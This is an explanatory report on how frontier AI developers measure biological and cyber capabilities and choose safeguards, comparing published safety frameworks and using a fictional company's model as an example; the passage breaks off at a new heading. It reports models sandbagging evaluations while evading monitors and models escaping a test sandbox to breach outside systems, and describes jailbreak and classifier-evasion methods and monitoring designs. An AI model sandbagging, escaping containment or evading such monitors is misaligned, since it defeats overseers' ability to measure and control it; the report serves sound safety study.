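# How measurements of an AI model's capabilities decide which safeguards it gets

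## How does a test of what a model can do lead to a decision about safeguards?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, able to write, program and answer questions across the sciences. Much of what it has learned is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. An explanation of why a cell culture keeps dying helps a vaccine researcher, but it would also help someone growing a pathogen as a weapon. The leading developers, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, therefore test how much a model could contribute to a biological attack, a cyberattack or harm on a similar scale before they release it. They use the results to decide which safeguards the model gets. A safeguard is any measure against the misuse of a dangerous ability, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and replies, or limiting who may use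 it.

Companies publish the rules that link test results to safeguards in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, but they have affected how companies release models. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

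*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a two-stage procedure. Developers first check whether a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. If it does, they apply safeguards, test them, and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The full sequence is a threat model, a capability threshold, capability evaluations, a judgement on whether the model has reached the threshold, the safeguards this requires, a test of those safeguards, and the release decision. The example that follows uses a fictional company, Tern, and its newly trained model, Tern 4; all figures about them are invented.

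### From a threat to a threshold

A threat model describes who might do what harm, by what route, and what stops them now. Developers usually draw it up with specialists in the relevant field, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). It also goes out of date. For cyberattacks, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends revising it regularly, because attackers keep finding new uses for AI tools and those tools shift the balance between attack and defence.

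Tern's specialists focus on a few people with money, a rented room and undergraduate training in biology who want to grow and release a known pathogen. These people can already download the scientific papers, but they struggle to work out why a step failed and what to try next, which the papers don't explain. A patient expert working beside them could help with this, and the specialists worry that Tern 4 could do the same.

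A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability. When a model reaches it, the developer must apply stated safeguards. For biology, most published frameworks use variations on one threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) defines it as whether a model can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. Tern adopts that wording.

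"Significantly" needs a comparison. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with other available means, such as internet search. The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) used search engines and textbooks as the baseline and deliberately excluded other companies' language models. Otherwise, each developer could have cited its rivals' dangerous models to argue that its own added nothing.

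A threshold of this kind describes what a model can do, but risk also depends on how many people want to do the harm and whether they can get the materials. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore calls capabilities an indirect proxy for risk, though a closer one than the main alternative, the amount of computing power used in training.

### Measuring the ability

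A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, regardless of what it will agree to do. Tern therefore tests a helpful-only model, a version of Tern 4 without refusal training. It also works on elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or further training to bring out the model's full ability. Without this work, the results would be limited by the testers' skill with the model, and a determined attacker might be more skilled.

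Evaluations differ in cost and in how much they prove. Tern begins with a cheap one, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. A very poor score would have been nearly enough to rule out the risk that Tern 4 could coach a beginner through a dangerous procedure, since a model that cannot answer basic questions about a procedure is unlikely to be able to teach it. Tern 4 scores higher than the specialists. This proves little about whether it can coach a beginner, but it means Tern cannot rule out the risk with this test, so Tern pays for one that more closely resembles the threat.

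Tern picks a test design that appears as an example in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Non-experts attempt safe tasks that require the same skills as weapons work, some with the model's help and some without it. Tern recruits 80 biology students and asks them to complete a harmless laboratory procedure. Of the 40 students with only internet search, 8 finish, compared with 13 of the 40 who also have the helpful-only model.

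The trial doesn't settle whether the model has reached the threshold. The success rate was 20% without the model and 32.5% with it, a difference of 12.5 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −7 to +32 points. The results are compatible with the model giving no uplift or more than doubling a beginner's chances of success.

The decision now depends on where the burden of proof lies. Ruling out a capability means showing with enough confidence that the model is below the threshold. Under METR's template, a developer that cannot rule out a capability has to put the corresponding safeguards in place or halt development and deployment until it can. Tern has the same rule, so it treats Tern 4 as if the model had reached the threshold. A company that acted only on proven uplift could have released the model with no extra safeguards, given the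 same results from the 80 students.

### What each safeguard does

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. Developers train it on examples of good refusals and good answers, or have people or other AI systems rate its replies and adjust it towards the highly rated ones. The model still has the ability to answer the harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum's report on mitigations cites research in which further training on a few dozen harmful examples undid the refusals. An attacker can often get around refusals without any training by using a jailbreak, a prompt that rephrases the request, splits it into steps or hides it in another context. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on most requests in a forbidden area, because building a weapon takes many answers. Developers can keep patching,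 but too much refusal training makes a model decline legitimate requests, such as medical questions, an error called over-refusal.

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that labels a request or a reply as allowed or not, and can block it. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. An output classifier checks the reply, so it can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question. In some systems, it checks the reply while the model is still producing it and can cut it off partway. A system with a fallback passes a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Attackers can evade classifiers by splitting a project into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is called a false positive.

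To monitor use after the event, the company keeps logs and searches them for patterns that don't show in any single exchange, and people review the doubtful cases. The company can then close an account or, if the case looks serious enough, call the police. Anthropic's 2023 policy required at least 30 days of logs for models at its next level of danger. This kind of monitoring can't take back an answer the model has already given, and it reduces users' privacy.

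Access limits determine who may use a model or some of its abilities. For dual-use work, the important form is trusted access, in which the developer lifts some safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. The standard example is vaccine researchers who need to discuss how a pathogen behaves.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of current practice, also covers filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Filtering removes a capability instead of guarding against its misuse, so where it works, the model scores lower on capability evaluations and may never reach the threshold.

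Clifford writes in *Preventing AI Misuse* that none of the available methods "are wholly reliable". Developers therefore combine them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, layers of flawed measures can protect much better than any one of them. If refusal training and a classifier each miss one attack in ten, together they miss one in a hundred only when their failures are unrelated. A disguise that fools both raises the figure towards one in ten.

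Tern decides on all four measures: refusal training, classifiers on both sides, log review, and a trusted-access programme for laboratories.

### Why one measurement is not enough

If Tern had tested only the finished product, with its refusals on, the students would have got little help from it and the model would have looked harmless. Anthropic warned of this kind of false negative in 2023. It also judged that an attacker who stole a model could almost certainly train its refusals away for less than 1% of the original training cost. Anthropic therefore based its threshold on the model's underlying knowledge and abilities, regardless of its refusals.

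The unguarded test shows that Tern 4 needs protection, but not whether the protection works. To find that out, Tern needs a second measurement, called red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to get past the safeguards on the version customers will use.

Tern hires twelve testers, a mix of biologists and experienced jailbreakers. They find a universal jailbreak in an afternoon when refusal training is the only safeguard. The jailbreak stops working when Tern switches on the classifiers, but after a week one tester gets through by asking for each step as part of an unrelated experiment. Tern retrains the classifiers on that trick and restarts the test. In the next 300 hours, the team extracts scattered fragments but finds no method that works on most questions. The stricter classifiers also block one in 200 ordinary biology questions, and Tern sends those questions to its older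 model, Tern 3.

### The frameworks of 2023

This double measurement goes back to the first published frameworks. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, crediting Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, now called METR, with developing the general idea. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own. Anthropic would deploy a level 3 model only after leading experts had spent at least dozens of hours per subject trying to get seriously dangerous help from it with its safeguards on, and had failed. If the safety measures for a level were not ready,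 Anthropic would pause.

Anthropic also had to avoid training past a threshold between two tests. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It would set the warning level for these tests with a sixfold margin in effective compute before the level that worried it. A model just below the warning level at one test would be tested again at four times the compute, which is still within the sixfold margin.

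OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which turned the two measurements into two scores. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. It would rate the model once before mitigation, using versions specially trained for the misuse in question, and once after mitigation, with the safeguards in place. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. OpenAI (2025) still described both limits as current in February 2025.

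On that scale, Tern 4 would be rated high before mitigation, the rating for a model that lets anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a known threat. After mitigation it might be rated medium, which is for models that give meaningful help only to experts.

OpenAI counted restricting a model to trusted parties as a possible mitigation, so the second score, given after mitigation, depended on both the model and its terms of release. The same model could be rated medium if released to fifty vetted laboratories and high if released to the public. OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations before and after mitigation, which was a weakness because an evaluation built to measure knowledge can end up measuring refusals when a model has safeguards. The company did say that it would look for the worst known case after mitigation as well. Anthropic required a sustained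 expert attack, which tested more directly whether safeguards hold.

### The release decision

Someone has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. In OpenAI's 2023 scheme, a specialist team proposed the scores, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed them, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Leadership could also decide without the advisory group. OpenAI promised outside audits of the evaluations, but it kept the decision within the company, which wanted to sell the model.

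The evidence is also hard to convert into a risk estimate. Tern knows that twelve people failed for 300 hours, but not how that translates into the chance that one of several million users succeeds over a year. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) says the field in general lacks a systematic way to get from safeguard tests to risk estimates that a decision-maker can act on, and offers a worked argument to fill that gap.

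Tern's chief executive approves a public release with every safeguard on, and separate access with looser biology filters for thirty vetted laboratories. Four months later a user reports a new jailbreak. Tern searches its logs and finds eleven accounts that had tried it, nine of them apparently out of curiosity. It suspends the other two, patches the classifier within days, and sends the red team back in, because the team's earlier 300 hours of testing were evidence about the system before attackers had learned to beat it.

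## Which level of capability calls for which safeguards?

Tern, the fictional company, had one threshold and chose its own safeguards once it had to treat Tern 4 as having reached that threshold. Real developers publish several thresholds, each with its own requirements. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems with enough access to commit sabotage, and one for AI that automates research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

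### From the size of the harm to the ability

A developer first decides how much harm is enough to count. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. It then tracks an area of ability only if the area meets five conditions:

- There is a plausible path from the ability to the harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
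- The harm could be severe.
- Attackers could not already do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with older tools such as those of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

Some abilities that sound dangerous do not meet these conditions. OpenAI decided that persuasion does not, and handles it under other policies. Nuclear weapons could cause severe enough harm, but OpenAI only keeps that risk under study. Building a bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot cannot supply. Much of the necessary expertise is also classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

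For the areas that remain, the developer identifies what stops attackers today and describes the ability that would remove that obstacle. Google DeepMind uses a similar method in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version appeared in September 2025. The company identifies the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and defines a critical capability level as the minimum ability a model would need for one of them.

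An attack with a known pathogen could kill thousands. OpenAI divides the work into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The obstacle identified by Tern's specialists is that a beginner whose experiment fails has no experienced colleague to ask. A model that could reliably fill that role would remove the obstacle. OpenAI therefore sets its High threshold in biology at meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables people with a basic technical background to create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic has a similar threshold, CB-1 for short, for systems that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage.

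Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a different attacker, a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a team has less need of a patient colleague, but to develop a new kind of weapon it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches the threshold if it can substitute for that specialist, so that the team could design, test and spread a novel agent with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. The baseline for comparison is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline moved forward with each new model, the next model would seem to add less, and the threshold would drift upwards.

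OpenAI's Critical level in biology partly overlaps with Anthropic's CB-2. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, when connected to the right equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. A model that could run a laboratory well enough to make a known, regulated pathogen would therefore be Critical for OpenAI, even if it could not replace any of the scarce specialists in Anthropic's definition of CB-2.

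In cybersecurity, the obstacle is time. There are many competent attackers, but breaking into a well-defended network takes them a long time, which limits how many targets they can attack. Automation would remove that limit, and the fear is that it would lead to many more attacks of familiar kinds. OpenAI rates a model High if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

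Attacks on the best-defended systems are limited by the scarcity of zero-day exploits, which target flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI generally defines a High ability as one that significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical ability as one that opens a new route with no ready precedent. Anthropic's current table has no cyber threshold.

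All these thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", "many" and "reasonably". OpenAI sets test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, but it decides whether the model has reached it by considering all the evidence, including how good the tests were. Two competent teams could derive the same threshold from the same threat model and still disagree about whether a model has reached it.

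### What each level requires

The attacker in the threat model also determines how strong the safeguards have to be. For CB-1, Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections, named after the third of its AI Safety Levels. They guard against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. To prevent misuse, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, with exemptions for trusted users. It also promises to keep looking for jailbreaks through red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who report them, and intelligence about attackers.

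In October 2024, Anthropic described the planned design as four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of the replies, and rapid patching of new jailbreaks. In the monitoring layer, a model that is cheap to run might scan for anything suspicious and pass it to a stronger one. To protect the weights, Anthropic planned to require several people's approval for access to them and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. The plan was not binding, but it shows how many safeguards a single threshold can trigger.

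An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also required a further capability assessment while the company upgraded a model to ASL-3, to confirm that the model did not need even stronger safeguards.

For CB-2, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider set of uses that covers the most likely routes to a novel weapon. It will also advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats. It recommends that the industry as a whole go further, with safeguards that even a well-resourced attacker could not reliably jailbreak, and security roughly at the fourth of the five levels that RAND, a research institute, has defined for protecting model weights. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally. It expects to meet the equivalent recommendation for CB-1, where the possible harm is smaller, but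 does not guarantee it.

OpenAI's two capability levels, High and Critical, differ in when safeguards are required. A High model needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm while it is being developed, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

The requirements also differ by area. A model rated High in biology needs protection against theft and against misuse by customers. One rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning actions its developers did not intend, before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale, because a model good at breaking into systems might get past the sandboxes and monitors that OpenAI relies on to control it. A model is rated High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career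 engineer as an assistant, and OpenAI requires only security controls at that level.

In 2025, OpenAI had not yet written its safeguard standard for models with Critical capability. Its rule was to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It began to specify them in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of the weights, and monitoring of all of Astra's work as an agent.

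OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring in detail. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. This is a substantial amount, and OpenAI uses it before the model has any customers.

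OpenAI also requires the monitoring for some models rated below Critical. The requirement applies whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in an evaluation. For Astra, OpenAI extended it to all tool use.

By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had reduced the Critical cyber standard to two requirements. Safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing zero-day exploits for hardened critical systems or carrying out entire attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without authorisation. OpenAI's measures against malicious users included stricter refusals for accounts it considered risky, and it planned to limit advanced security work to a small group of testers at first.

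### Who decides

At OpenAI, the evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group first reads a report on the model's capabilities. It can then find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reads a second report, on the safeguards, and recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. It also considers what other companies' models already make possible. As in 2023, the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms, so the group provides expertise but little independence.

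At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do based on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal risk argument that a model adds little to the danger other developers' models already pose.

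### Warnings before the threshold

Safeguards take months to build, so a developer that waits for a model to cross a threshold may have nothing ready. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross one. Google DeepMind's early-warning evaluations have an alert threshold set below the critical capability level, meant to flag a model before it reaches that level. One critical level covers giving attackers with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Another covers help with high-impact cyberattacks. Once a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind's governance body must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the model's general release.

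It is hard to know how far below the level the alert should be set. Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold margin in effective compute for the same purpose. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but an early warning is most useful when capabilities improve unevenly.

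### The rules side by side

Meta and xAI wrote a different kind of rule. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes and rates a model by how much it would help someone bring one about. A High model would give significant help, but not enough to carry out the whole scenario. Meta would withhold it until safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level. A Critical model would uniquely enable the outcome, and Meta would stop developing it if it could not mitigate the risk. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its own five conditions.

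Under xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, published in August 2025, a system could be deployed only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for help with things like biological weapons. Unlike a capability threshold, which concerns what the underlying model could do, this limit concerns how the finished product behaves.

| Developer | Threshold | Ability described | Safeguards required | Who decides |
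|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | CB-1 | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3: classifiers, trusted access, continual search for jailbreaks, security controls | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | CB-2 | Substitution for the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | At least ASL-3, over a wider set of uses; advice to policymakers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
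| OpenAI, April 2025 | High, biology and chemistry | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High, cybersecurity | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | The same |
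| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical, biology or cybersecurity | Novel biological threats or unaided synthesis; zero-day exploits in many critical systems or novel attacks from a broad goal | Safeguards during development as well; a halt until OpenAI has specified them | The same |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capability levels | Help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case before general release | Internal governance body |
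| Meta, February 2025 | High and Critical | Significant help towards a catastrophic outcome; uniquely enabling one | High: no release until the risk is moderate. Critical: stop development if mitigation fails | Meta's leadership |
| xAI, August 2025 | Answer rate | None; the limit applies to the finished system | Fewer than one in 20 restricted queries answered | xAI |

### A list, a result or an argument

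The entries in the fourth column take three forms: a fixed list of measures, a result that the safeguards must achieve, and a case that the developer argues separately for each model. Most developers mix these forms, and each one leaves something different to judgement.

With a fixed list, the developer complies by having the listed measures in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the first version of Anthropic's policy roughly this way, as capability levels with corresponding mitigations that the company had to implement. OpenAI's security requirements for High models are a clearer example, and include multi-factor authentication, access limited to what each job requires, and staff on call around the clock. An auditor can check that all of these are in place, but that doesn't establish whether they are enough. Under a list, Tern would have complied as soon as it switched on its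 refusal training, classifiers, log review and trusted access, although a tester got through all of it within a week. Anthropic's list partly addresses this problem by requiring classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. But that ties the minimum to an older product, and somebody still has to choose the test that compares the two.

A standard of result specifies what safeguards must achieve and lets the developer choose how. Anthropic's earlier ASL-3 standard required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Tern would have failed such a standard on the day its tester got past the safeguards. It might have passed after it retrained the classifiers and the red team spent 300 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, if 300 hours counts as persistent.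 Neither Anthropic's standard nor OpenAI's includes a figure for how many hours are enough.

For each way the harm could come about, OpenAI's staff choose safeguards, a method of measuring how well each one works, and a level it must reach. They can argue that users cannot extract the ability, that monitoring would catch them before they did too much harm, or that the people with access are trustworthy. The framework gives examples of suitable evidence, such as how much effort red-teamers need to succeed, but it doesn't state how much effort is enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is largely fair, because OpenAI has committed to a procedure in which it sets its own pass mark for each release, so the resulting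 level of safety can vary.

xAI's limit does have a number, but the result depends on the questions. Imagine a test with 1,000 restricted queries, of which 900 are blunt and 100 are cleverly disguised. If the system refuses every blunt one and answers 40 of the disguised ones, its answer rate is 4% and it passes. An attacker who disguises every request would get an answer 40% of the time.

The third form requires the developer to use whatever evidence it has to argue that the model is safe enough. Anthropic now recommends this for the industry because AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which tests and safeguards will be needed. At CB-1, it says, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. One argument may cover many models. Anthropic publishes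 its risk reports every three to six months, and it analyses a new public model separately only if that model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, similarly proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run can continue. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because AI systems are hard to analyse with the rigour expected in aviation or nuclear power.

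An argued case can address questions that a list or a pass mark leaves out. Tern would have to explain why the failure of twelve testers is evidence about several million users, and what its log review would catch if the classifiers failed. But much then depends on who judges the explanation. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Its own policy, though, guarantees an outside review only if a model has reached the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits information important for judging the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A model could reach CB-1, or even CB-2, without meeting either condition.

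## What is measured, and on which version of the model?

A developer needs to know what its model can do, and a refusal gives almost no information about that. OpenAI has an internal test of requests for advanced hacking work, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 with its standard guardrails completed 1.5% of them, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted security professionals and trained to refuse less, completed 95%. OpenAI also trained it in exploit development, which may explain part of the gap. But OpenAI rated both models High in cybersecurity, which is below Critical.

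### Testing without the refusals

A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from June, for example, covers two products that share weights. Fable 5 is for the general public and has classifiers that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of vetted partners can use it.

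With its classifiers switched off, the model still refuses requests because of its training. In Anthropic's general safety tests, Mythos 5 still gave harmless replies to 97% of harmful requests. Anthropic therefore used an earlier helpful-only version for the expert red-teaming, the uplift trials and the automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final Mythos 5 for the automated tests on novel biology and an exercise on a plant disease, because those tasks tended not to provoke refusals. For cybersecurity, it tested Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, which is also the version its partners get.

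Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final model, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. The helpful-only version also sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

Underperformance can be hard to spot, though. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations ("sandbagging") without being caught. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can easily score below its ability but can hardly score above it unless it has seen the answers or found a way to cheat.

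Reducing refusals also makes testing more dangerous, so these tests require properly isolating the model. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from OpenAI's test environment while OpenAI was running them with reduced refusals on hacking tasks. They gained internet access and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports.

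### Several snapshots and full effort

A snapshot is a copy of the model from one point in its training. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic tested several snapshots with safety training, several helpful-only ones and the final candidate for release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model explains that it tested several because some did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work. To be cautious, Anthropic counted the scores of all the snapshots it tested.

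Suppose one snapshot scores 0.70 in biology and 0.50 in cybersecurity, and another scores 0.60 and 0.65. The assessment then uses the higher score in each area, 0.70 and 0.65, although neither snapshot achieved both. Scores also vary by chance, so the highest of several tends to be too high. Overestimating an ability is the safer mistake when the aim is to rule it out. Anthropic also learned from testing throughout training how fast the dangerous abilities were growing, and considered this alongside the final scores.

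The result also depends on elicitation. OpenAI ran its safety tests for the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the models that way. Somebody planning an attack would use higher settings, so capability tests have to use them too. Anthropic tested the best Opus 4.5 snapshots with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it replies. It also repeated the agentic tests, in which the model works through many steps with tools.

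Test results depend on the tester's skill as well as the settings. In Anthropic's experience, getting the best scientific work out of a model takes scientific expertise, practice with language models and, often, several rounds of revision. This is one reason the more convincing tests are expensive.

### Automated tests for known weapons

Automated benchmarks are the cheapest method. Specialists have to write the questions, but a developer can then run them on every snapshot for little more than the price of computing time. Anthropic used three automated tests for CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and set a score on each that would count as notable.

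The first is a set of multiple-choice virology questions that include images, from the Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The mark was human experts' average score, 0.221. Mythos 5 scored 0.56, its predecessor Mythos Preview 0.57, and the less capable Opus 4.8 0.47. All three beat the mark, so it no longer distinguishes recent models from one another.

The second test consists of two long virology tasks, in which the model must plan a complex process from start to finish. The threshold was a score above 0.80. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one task and 0.77 on the other, where it did slightly worse than Mythos Preview (0.81) and the older Opus 4.7 (0.82). Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter replies, which often left out small steps that earn points, and did not treat it as a real loss of ability. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that a model can miss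 a threshold because of its writing style.

The third is SecureBio's test of whether a model can design DNA that would still work and would get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. It covers ten pathogens. Anthropic's low-concern mark requires success against at least one screening method for all ten, and its high-concern mark requires success against every method for at least one pathogen. Mythos 5 produced viable designs for two of the ten on at least one method, so it did not meet the low-concern mark. Anthropic is not confident that differences in this score would carry over to the real world.

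These results are mixed, but little depended on them. Anthropic had not ruled out CB-1 for earlier, weaker models, so it would have treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 unless it found compelling evidence that it had not. Because the ASL-3 protections stayed on by default, a test that took little effort could support the decision but was unlikely to change it.

### Automated tests for novel weapons

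Tests for CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, have to compare the model with scarce specialists. Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on two tasks that use unpublished data, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

In one test, the model gets a set of RNA sequences, each with a measured score, but no explanation of what the score measures. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Anthropic ran each model eight times, with two hours of tool use per attempt.

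A model reached the lower of two marks if its average beat the 75th percentile of the human participants, and the upper mark if its average beat the best participant. Mythos 5 passed the lower mark in both prediction and design. It also beat the 90th percentile in prediction, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any participant had.

Anthropic then repeated the task with much more elicitation, giving the models eight scored reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, up to 24 hours of tool use and twice as many tokens. Mythos 5 improved on every measure except prediction across the whole set. The two-hour version had understated what it could do with more time and some past results to learn from. The human participants never had those advantages, so their results can't be fairly compared with the models' results on the longer version.

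The other task uses a harmless virus whose shell carries DNA in gene therapies. The model has to estimate whether each of 1,000 modified versions of the shell would assemble correctly. The threshold was beating a simple application of ESM-2, a specialised protein model, by reasoning alone. Mythos 5 did so, but so had every model Anthropic tested from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards.

Anthropic learned more from a variation of the task, in which it supplied training data from a different type of the virus that could easily mislead the models. The earlier models' predictions got worse, while those of Mythos 5 held steady, which suggests that Mythos 5 was better at judging which data to trust. The exercise took 40 runs per model, each using a graphics processor for up to a day. That costs far more than a quiz but much less than a trial with people.

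Anthropic describes both tasks as necessary but insufficient indicators, since they cover only an early part of what a novel weapon would require.

### People working with the model

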